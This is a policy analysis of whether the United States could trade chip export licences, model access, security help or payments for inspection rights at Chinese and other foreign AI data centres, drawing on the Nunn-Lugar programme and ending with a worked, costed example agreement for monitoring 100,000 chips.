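Cash is probably the weakest offer to China. A rich government would want an enormous sum to reveal how its military uses AI, and it could spend the money on more chips. Some members of Congress called CTR a subsidy for Russian weapons, and that objection would be stronger against a large payment to China.

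Small payments to companies make more sense. They could cover the cost of the staff time an inspection takes up and of any time that expensive machines sit idle. A company would then have one less reason to resist, but its government would still have to agree.

### Where the chip rules stand

The most valuable thing the United States controls is permission to buy its AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who gets a licence, and since October 2022 it has mostly tightened the rules on China.

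The United States loosened one of its chip export controls on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200, and of chips with similar or lower performance, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders. For each product, the total processing power sold to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment before they leave the United States. The application must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer will keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips over a network.

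In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that providing computing over a network was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China.

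The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the Bureau uses to compare chips. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so about 570 of the most powerful chips it covers would reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

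| Buyer or destination | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips up to about the H200 | Case by case, with laboratory tests and customer screening |
| Buyers in China, more powerful chips | Officials presume refusal |
| Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Licence required, and officials presume refusal |
| Data centres renting significant compute to Chinese companies | Licence required since 19 November, case by case |
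| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required since 19 November, except for American-headquartered companies, whose suppliers must file reports |

The requirement in the third row dates from November 2023. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force.

### Whether a licence brings a right to look

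The January rule specifies no location check or site visit after delivery. The Bureau says it will confirm parts of an application "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit. A laboratory test in America shows only what left the country. The summary of the November rule mentions checks on customers and reports from exporters, but not inspections. Individual licences are normally confidential, and some may contain stricter terms.

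Congress may soon require more. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters use a mechanism to detect whether chips have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one option. Other options are statements from the companies and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a host who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. CTR had the same weakness because it gave hosts 30 days' notice.

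The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which is a member of the association, put nothing in writing.

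According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by 4 December congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chip bills were not yet law. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200.

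### Chips as payment to China

Under CTR the United States bought the equipment and gave it away. With a chip licence, the recipient pays for the chips and the United States only permits their export. The US government may also collect some revenue. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 per cent duty, announced the day before the January rule took effect, on importing similar chips into the United States. Chips made abroad have to enter the country for testing before they can go to China, so the duty probably applies to many of them.

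The cost to the United States is the harm the chips do in Chinese hands, less the gain from selling them. Let s be the value of a batch of chips to the recipient, beyond its best alternative, and d the net cost of that batch to the payer. With c, b and v as in the earlier bargaining model (the recipient's cost of being seen, its own gain from the project and the payer's value of access), the number of batches n has to satisfy

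(c − b)/s < n < v/d

Suppose, for illustration, that a batch of 10,000 chips is worth 4 to the recipient and has a net cost of 5 to the payer. The recipient needs at least 40 to accept inspections, which the payer values at 80. Both sides could then accept any deal of 10 to 16 batches, or 100,000 to 160,000 chips.

Now suppose the recipient's own factories improve, so that a batch is worth only 2 to it. It then needs more than 20 batches, but the payer will still give at most 16, so no deal is possible. But chips that add less to the recipient's capability should also do less harm. If the net cost of a batch falls to 2.5, the payer can offer up to 32, and a deal is possible again. A deal therefore remains possible if the harm from the chips falls about as fast as their value to the recipient.

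China does not seem very interested in the H200. Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting weaker chips to gain independence, and is even less likely to want American chips that come with American inspectors. The price or the licence conditions may also have put buyers off. A more powerful chip would be more tempting, but it would do more harm, and the AI Overwatch Act would stop American negotiators from offering one.

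Chips also add directly to the capability that the payer wants to monitor, which CTR's cranes and dump trucks did not. Monitoring the imported chips does not solve this. Suppose China has 100,000 chips of its own and uses half of them to answer customers' questions. It then imports 50,000 equally powerful chips under inspection and uses those to serve the customers instead. All 100,000 domestic chips are now available for unmonitored training, and the inspectors would find no violations. Representative Solomon complained that CTR aid freed the recipient's own money in the same way. A right to inspect only the imported chips would therefore be a poor return. The payer should ask for broader access, such as a declaration of the country's total compute and visits to some of the domestic sites.

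The best argument for offering chips anyway is that the licences may lose their value. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China but argues that China will still get very powerful AI, only later. If so, a payer that waits will have less to trade. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the payer could release them in yearly instalments and stop if the visits stopped. But chips already delivered would keep working, so the payer would want to keep each instalment small.

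### Countries that host imported chips

Malaysia, Brazil and the others on the November list are in some ways better candidates. They depend more heavily on imports, and their data centres are less likely to hold military secrets they want to keep from the United States. In the model, s is high and c is low, as it was for Kazakhstan when the country sold its uranium.

Officials have considered such terms in a draft rule, reported by Reuters in March 2026, that would have made the conditions stricter as orders grew. According to TrendForce, buyers seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed assurances from their government, and installations approaching 200,000 might have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials. Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* adds that the largest projects would have required commitments to invest in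 American AI infrastructure. This was close to trading chips for access, except that the host would also have paid for the chips and invested in America. None of these tiers appears in the summary of the November rule.

Offering export licences in return for inspections may cause resentment, because buyers in the five countries did not need these licences before 19 November. The United States would seem to be demanding inspections in return for restoring what they had. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten their export status. Such threats can get a country to sign an agreement, but CTR's experience with closed buildings suggests that a reluctant host can still keep visitors off the access list.

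The access is also less valuable. A visit to a data centre in Malaysia could show that chips had vanished or that a Chinese company was renting thousands of them, but it would not reveal what anyone was doing in a data centre in China. The exemption for American-headquartered companies is sensible, because the US government can question them at home, but it means some of the largest sites may never need a licence that could carry inspection terms.

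### Access to American models

The United States could instead let Chinese organisations use its leading AI models over the internet. The developers would keep the models' weights on their own computers and could end the service the day inspections stopped. The service would be easier to withdraw than a chip and would add no compute to China.

It would carry risks, because a customer can collect a model's answers to train a competitor, a technique called distillation, or use the model to plan cyberattacks. The service might also be worth little to the Chinese government, because an American company could read its questions and an American official could cut off its access. Chinese businesses would probably value the service more, but they do not decide whether inspectors may enter a military data centre.

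Handing over the weights themselves would be a much larger payment, and it could never be taken back. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Bessent likewise called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, so the Trump administration is unlikely to offer China a better model.

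### Security help and monitoring equipment

Helping to protect data centres from thieves would be a close parallel to CTR's alarms and fences. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to steal a dangerous model, so the recipient gains from the project itself, as Russia did when it got better protection for its plutonium. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue that began in 2019, considers whether the two countries could coordinate against this sort of misuse.

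Security help for AI facilities has drawbacks that the fences supplied under CTR did not. Protection that keeps out criminals also keeps out American intelligence agencies, which is a disadvantage for the United States. China would also suspect that American security equipment contained a backdoor. Both governments would be more comfortable if the United States shared only general methods and China bought and installed its own equipment. But then Americans would have no work to do on the site, and under CTR access came largely with the work. The United States might get a written account of how a site protects its models, but it would rarely get to send anyone inside.

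The payer could also buy the cameras, seals and meters that monitoring requires, as it did at the Russian uranium plants. This does very little harm, because the equipment doesn't improve the host's AI. It is also a weak inducement, because a host that refuses monitoring doesn't need the equipment. Paying for it lowers the host's costs slightly but doesn't reduce the loss of secrecy, so the payer would have to offer something else as well.

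The offer might include status. In Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Kyle Chan says President Xi Jinping wants China to lead in shaping the global governance of AI, including technical standards. Giving China a prominent role in writing the monitoring rules would cost the United States little money and would partly answer the objection that inspections are something Americans do to other people. Ukraine, too, seems to have cared more about its standing with the West than about CTR's money.

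### What is different from the 1990s

Even a good offer would face a problem that CTR's managers did not have. Under START there was an agreed surplus of weapons to dismantle, but no treaty between the United States and China limits compute or forbids particular training runs, so inspectors would have no agreed limit to check against. The two governments could begin with a more modest promise, such as reporting every data centre above a certain size. Inspectors could then check those reports, although each side would still be free to build as much as it liked.

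Ownership is also more complicated for AI facilities. The Pentagon lost its rocket fuel plant partly because it had signed with one Russian ministry while another owned the fuel. In a data centre, one company may own the building, a second the chips and a third the model running on them. An agreement between governments would need domestic laws, or contracts with each company, before inspectors could count on access.

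Unlike the Russian military, which worried that visitors would learn about its warheads, these companies also have commercial secrets. A Chinese AI company would fear that American inspectors might pass its methods to American competitors, and it would have customers' data to protect. The uranium monitors avoided a similar problem by measuring only what they needed, which is a reason to ask narrow questions about a data centre, such as how many chips it holds and how heavily they have been used.

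Copying is harder to deal with. A company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere, so a payer cannot be confident that a model it paid to have deleted is gone. The January rule already has this problem. It bars companies that rent out the licensed chips from giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips, but it provides no specific way to detect a copied file. Chips and electricity cannot be copied, though, so promises about future training or running models at large scale are easier to check than promises about existing models.

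China would probably also ask to inspect American sites, since its position is much stronger than Russia's was in 1992. Before the November summit, Bessent himself said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Reciprocal visits are a burden on the host, but they are also something the United States can offer China in return for access. They give China no extra compute, and China cannot get them elsewhere. If each country values seeing the other's facilities more than it minds showing its own, the two can agree without offering anything else. Agreement is harder for the country in the lead because it has more to hide. American laboratories would bear most of the burden on the American side, and they have more reason to challenge visits legally than the Russian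 navy had under Cooperative Threat Reduction.

Fear of misuse might make up for some of these problems, because it gives both governments a reason to cooperate even if they do not trust each other. But it is mainly a reason to exchange warnings about criminals and terrorists. A government can share those warnings without revealing anything about its most advanced projects, which are what its rival most wants to see.

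### The dialogue that followed the summits

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about what to offer in exchange for access to AI facilities. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Tsinghua University's Sun (2026) counts that meeting as constructive progress.

The present talks grew out of a series of meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026. After the first meeting, the two sides planned a new dialogue on AI risks. When Xi visited the White House in September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents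 and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

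At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement is the closest thing the two countries have to a shared rule on AI, but access to data centres would do little to check it, because inspectors can count chips and measure how busy they are but can't tell from this whether an officer approved an attack.

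None of these announcements gives either country a right to count chips, visit a data centre or see what a model was trained on. An incident channel provides transparency only when the sender decides to use it. The summit also left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Washington could fairly easily connect the two subjects, because the same people on the American side are close to both the payment and the talks. The November chip rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the Treasury Secretary has been the public voice of the dialogue. Washington has chosen to tighten the chip rules and talk about testing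 methods, without offering to trade one for the other.

### Arguments over linking concessions to transparency

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the US-China dialogue. They oppose an arms-control style of deal and want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse. They also want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, because the Geneva meeting stalled.

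Under their approach, an exchange about cyberattacks could continue during a quarrel over chips. CTR lacked this separation in 2002, when a dispute about biological laboratories held up new work on missiles. But a dialogue without concessions offers a government nothing in return for letting inspectors in, so it is unlikely to produce more than each side would volunteer anyway. RAND gives similar advice for a different reason. It prefers topics such as risk management frameworks and agreed "red lines" because they are less likely than technical cooperation to help China's AI development.

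The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) more ambitiously proposes that the two governments discuss pacing the development of the most advanced AI, define their most urgent safety concerns and share some research. Any real agreement on pacing would need monitoring, and shared research could be part of what is offered in exchange. However, the Center presents the sharing mainly as a way to help the two governments keep AI under human control, and doesn't go as far as saying that China should open its data centres in return.

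Foster and the other supporters of the Chip Security Act come closest to backing a link, since they would make chip exports depend on a way to check where the chips are. The Act is meant to stop smuggling. It would help the United States find its own products, much as CTR's auditors looked for the trucks CTR had supplied, but would reveal little about Chinese chips or models. It would, however, get buyers and manufacturers used to the idea that they may have to keep accounting for a product after it is exported.

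No published proposal appears to work out a Nunn–Lugar programme for AI in detail, with a named recipient, a payment and a right of entry, though a search of such a fast-growing literature could easily miss one. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends that Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center do outreach and help arrange future dialogues, neither of which involves paying for access to a data centre.

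## A worked agreement for monitored data centres

The agreement below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. A payer and a recipient agree to five years of monitoring at five data centres, which together hold 100,000 AI chips in twenty halls of 5,000. For simplicity, every chip performs like Nvidia's H100, at about 10^15 operations a second. The recipient promises to use these chips only for inference, not for training. It also gives up its oldest 10,000 chips for destruction. In return, the payer improves the sites' protection against theft, supplies the monitoring equipment, buys the surrendered chips and makes a regular payment for access.

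The promise is modest, because the recipient may still train models elsewhere. But it gives inspectors something definite to check, and researchers have tried to distinguish training from inference in several recent experiments.

### What it would cost

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion new. The location-check prices in the table come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), and every other figure is an assumption.

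| Item | Five-year cost | Basis | When the payer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrades at five sites | $100 million | Assumed, $20 million a site | Site by site, after inspecting the work |
| Monitoring equipment for the 90,000 remaining chips | $45 million | Assumed, $500 a chip | Hall by hall, after a successful trial |
| Software for location checks | $1 million | Sourced, upper estimate | When the software works |
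| Servers for location checks | $62.5 million | Sourced, upper estimate of $12.5 million a year | Yearly |
| Inspectors | $50 million | Assumed, $10 million a year | As the work is done |
| Buying back 10,000 chips | $100 million | Assumed, $10,000 a chip | After each batch is destroyed |
| Access payments | $100 million | Assumed, $5 million a quarter | After each quarter of full access |
| **Total** | **$458.5 million** | | |

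The total is about 15 per cent of the price of the chips. Inspection need not be the main expense. Rough calculations in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear inspections that states already accept. The access payment is the least certain figure, because nobody knows what a recipient would charge for being monitored.

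### Declaring the chips

> "Within 120 days, the recipient will give the payer a register of every AI chip at the five sites, listing each chip's type, serial number, hall and network connections. The companies that own the buildings, the chips and the models are parties to this agreement."

The second sentence is there because the owner of Russia's rocket fuel never signed the agreement to dispose of it. The deadline comes from Scher and colleagues, who also want an updated register every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip.

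Some chips will be removed from the halls for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the five sites would replace about 450 chips a year, and a dishonest recipient could pass off diverted chips as routine replacements. The illustration therefore uses another rule from the draft treaty, under which a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until monitors certify its destruction.

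The register commits the recipient to a statement that inspectors can test, but it does not by itself prove how many chips there are, where they are or what they are doing.

### The first count

> "During the first count, no chip may enter or leave any of the sites. After arriving, the payer's inspectors will choose 300 serial numbers at random, and the recipient will show them each of those chips switched on."

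Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 registered chips are missing. By the same reasoning as for the Ukrainian trucks,

probability of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951

or about 95 per cent. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspectors would have to check about 2,950 chips to restore it to 95.

The clause requires working chips because copied serial numbers can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to answer a challenge from the inspectors,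 which a dummy cannot do.

The count is good evidence that most of the registered chips exist and were at the declared sites that day, but it doesn't show what work they were doing.

### Chips that are not on the register

The 95 per cent figure applies only to chips on the register. Inspectors choose serial numbers from that list, so they cannot select a chip that is not on it. If the recipient has another 50,000 chips in a building it never declared, the inspectors could check all 100,000 registered chips and find everything in order.

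Baker describes how the early nuclear inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, including Iraq's.

Finding hidden chips takes other methods, and these work best on large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. A state that actively conceals a site could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips there. Sales records help to limit how many chips could be hidden in total. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, which is ten times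 the number in this agreement.

Insiders might also reveal a hidden site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower schemes and staff interviews relatively ready to use, but the success of both depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

Undeclared chips inside a declared site are easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a site's electricity use with what its registered chips should need. At one kilowatt a chip, a site with 20,000 registered chips should use about 20 megawatts. But if the recipient runs those chips at 90 per cent of full power, it can run 2,000 undeclared ones without exceeding the expected total.

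### Installing the monitors

> "The payer will supply cameras and seals for the doors, a power meter outside each hall and a current sensor for each chip. Experts from both sides will test the equipment first. The payer will install the sensors in one hall for a one-year trial before it buys more."

The trial is necessary because monitors can already count and locate chips fairly well but are much less able to tell what the chips are doing.

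| Check | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to chips that are switched on | Number and location of the chips in the sample | Ready now |
| Live video tour directed by an inspector | The same, less reliably | Ready now, but a host could stage or fake it |
| Demand to deliver a chip within 48 hours | That the chip was nearby | New, possible within about a year |
| Timing of a chip's replies | Rough location of a connected chip | Prototype exists, needs software and servers |
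| Current sensor on a chip | Whether the chip is training a model | Laboratory results from a single chip |
| Recording network traffic and rerunning the work | Whether the declared work matches the records | Pilot on one rack of servers |
| Monitoring built into the chip | Potentially the most detail about its work | Needs years of development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that states could probably get around monitors on or beside the chips until researchers made substantial progress. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, still described the technical tools as not ready to deploy in his overview of 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*.

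The sensors that measure electrical current are still promising. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. From five seconds of readings, the software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise the training. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to a model into ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An extra test for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even an imperfect monitor makes cheating more expensive.

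*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The software learns what the current looks like during permitted work and raises an alarm at anything different. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

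That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 90,000 chips would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps respond only when many connected chips trigger alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Nobody appears to have tested this at a working data centre.

The recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm level are another weak point. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings could completely hide one form of cheating. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. In the illustration, the payer's staff would therefore choose the software for these recordings and watch it run on machines cut off from the network.

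Other methods are further from use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from a whole site's electricity use, but it uses simulated data because real measurements were not available. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses a power record to calculate an upper limit on hidden computing, but leaves open how useful such limits can be.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that separate computers can rerun the declared work and compare the results. The device would make a secretly trained model harder to smuggle out, but would not directly stop anyone from training one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Another company,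 Lucid Computing, is testing monitors on H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. The illustration leaves out traffic capture for now because the traffic would include customers' data.

For the first year, the payer would need a cruder check on the work. Scher and colleagues point out that, as of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. The recipient could replace the fast cables between its servers with slow ones, and inspectors could see the change. Slow cables would obstruct large training runs but wouldn't prove that none took place, and new training methods that need less communication would make this check less effective.

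### Payment by milestone and the buy-back

The payer releases money for each site only after inspecting the finished work there, as under CTR's service contracts. The inspection proves that the equipment is in place and works, but it gives the payer no new information about chip numbers.

The buy-back proceeds in ten batches of 1,000 chips. Monitors check each chip's secret key, seal the batch in a container and follow it to the shredder. Payment comes after the shredding. This process proves that 10,000 particular chips will never work again, which is the agreement's only permanent result.

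It does not prove that the recipient has less compute. The $100 million would buy 3,200 new H100s at the 2025 price. If a newer chip did a little over three times the work of an H100 at the same price, the recipient could use the payment to replace all the compute it gave up. The buy-back is therefore poor value unless the payer can also limit the supply of replacements, for example through export licences, or the recipient accepts a ceiling on its total compute.

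### Regular inspections

> "Four times a year, on 24 hours' notice, the payer may check 300 chips chosen at random. Between visits it may test the location of any connected chip, or ask the recipient to deliver named chips to the payer's embassy within 48 hours."

Repeated visits make up for small samples. If the same 100 chips stay missing all year, inspectors have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one gap over four visits, compared with 26 per cent in a single visit. Short notice also gives the host less time to borrow replacement chips than the 30 days CTR allowed.

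The location test measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometres away. Ordinary networks are slower, so the test has to allow for delays. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use a fast private line to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or could take control of the server. The test also does not work on a chip that is in a crate or disconnected.

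Together, these checks give fairly strong evidence about the number and location of registered chips through the year. Evidence about what the chips are used for would still depend on the slow cables and, if the trial succeeds, the current sensors.

### Disputes and exit

> "If the payer's staff cannot enter a hall, or its monitors stop working, the recipient will switch off the chips in that hall within 24 hours. Access payments stop until entry resumes, and all existing procedures remain in force. Either side may leave on 180 days' notice, with monitoring until the last day and a final joint count."

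The rule about switching off adapts one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require chips to stay off whenever monitors cannot tell what the chips are doing. The rule has to work faster than an ordinary diplomatic dispute can be settled, because a hall of 5,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take only about six days to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for any training run.

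A meter outside the hall can confirm that the chips are not drawing power from the grid, but not that they are still inside. The final count therefore checks their number and location one last time.

### If chips promised for destruction go elsewhere

> "If the recipient cannot present a chip on the destruction list within 48 hours, it loses the payment for that batch and for the current quarter's access."

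The recipient would lose $15 million over a single missing chip, so it has little reason to sell only a few. But if smugglers paid $20,000 a chip, it might sell the whole batch of 1,000 for $20 million, $5 million more than the penalty. The payer would notice at once, because it checks every chip before shredding, but it could not get the chips back. The clause also does not cover chips that the recipient sold or hid before it wrote the register.

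A higher buy-back price would reduce the temptation, but it would also give the recipient more money for new chips and a reason to buy worn-out chips elsewhere and resell them to the payer. Once the register is complete, the fixed list of serial numbers prevents this resale.

### If the host closes one hall

If the recipient says that one hall now does military work, the dispute clause requires it to switch off the hall's chips. The payer can then choose 30 of them at random and ask to have them brought to its embassy. If a tenth of the hall's chips were gone, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 was missing, provided the recipient could not get it back in time. Nobody from the payer's side would have to enter the hall, and removing chips that are already switched off interrupts no work.

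The payer cannot force the recipient to do either. If the recipient keeps the hall running, it loses $5 million a quarter, which is small compared with the roughly $156 million that 5,000 new chips would cost. It could also run the chips on a generator inside the hall, where the meter would not register the electricity. The payer would know that it could no longer monitor the hall, but not what the recipient was doing there.

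### If the measurements expose commercial secrets

> "Raw measurements will stay in a sealed box at the site. Only an alarm and the hall number may leave it. Both sides will agree on how often the sensors take readings, and the recipient may examine identical boxes before installation."

A company has good reason to worry about a sensor on its chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Their own results suggest that taking fewer readings could partly remedy this, because the software performed almost as well with 1/256 as many. The box would serve as an information barrier, like those designed for plutonium.

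Even with fewer readings, the clause could still let valuable information out, and inspectors may remember what they see in the halls. The clause also makes alarms harder to resolve. If the payer receives only an alarm, it cannot tell whether a training run or a fault triggered it, and finding out may require the data that the recipient wants to protect.

Either side might also fear that the other has tampered with the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies hidden backdoors as a risk of building technology together, but still describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. If the two sides designed the box together before signing the agreement, they would at least learn whether both can accept one.

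### If the host stops needing the money

> "At either side's request, the parties will discuss replacing the access payments with export licences, visits to the payer's own data centres or another benefit of similar value."

The access payments are $20 million a year, for sites whose remaining 90,000 chips would cost about $2.8 billion new. A prosperous company might give up the payments to be rid of the inspectors. The clause lets the payer offer something the recipient still wants, and the exit clause gives the payer 180 days to try. The payer also pays in arrears, so it stops spending when the access ends.

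Neither clause can prevent the recipient from leaving the agreement. Once the monitors were gone and the fast cables were back, the 90,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than eight hours. The payer would still have its old records and would know that 10,000 chips no longer exist, but the recipient might already have replaced them.
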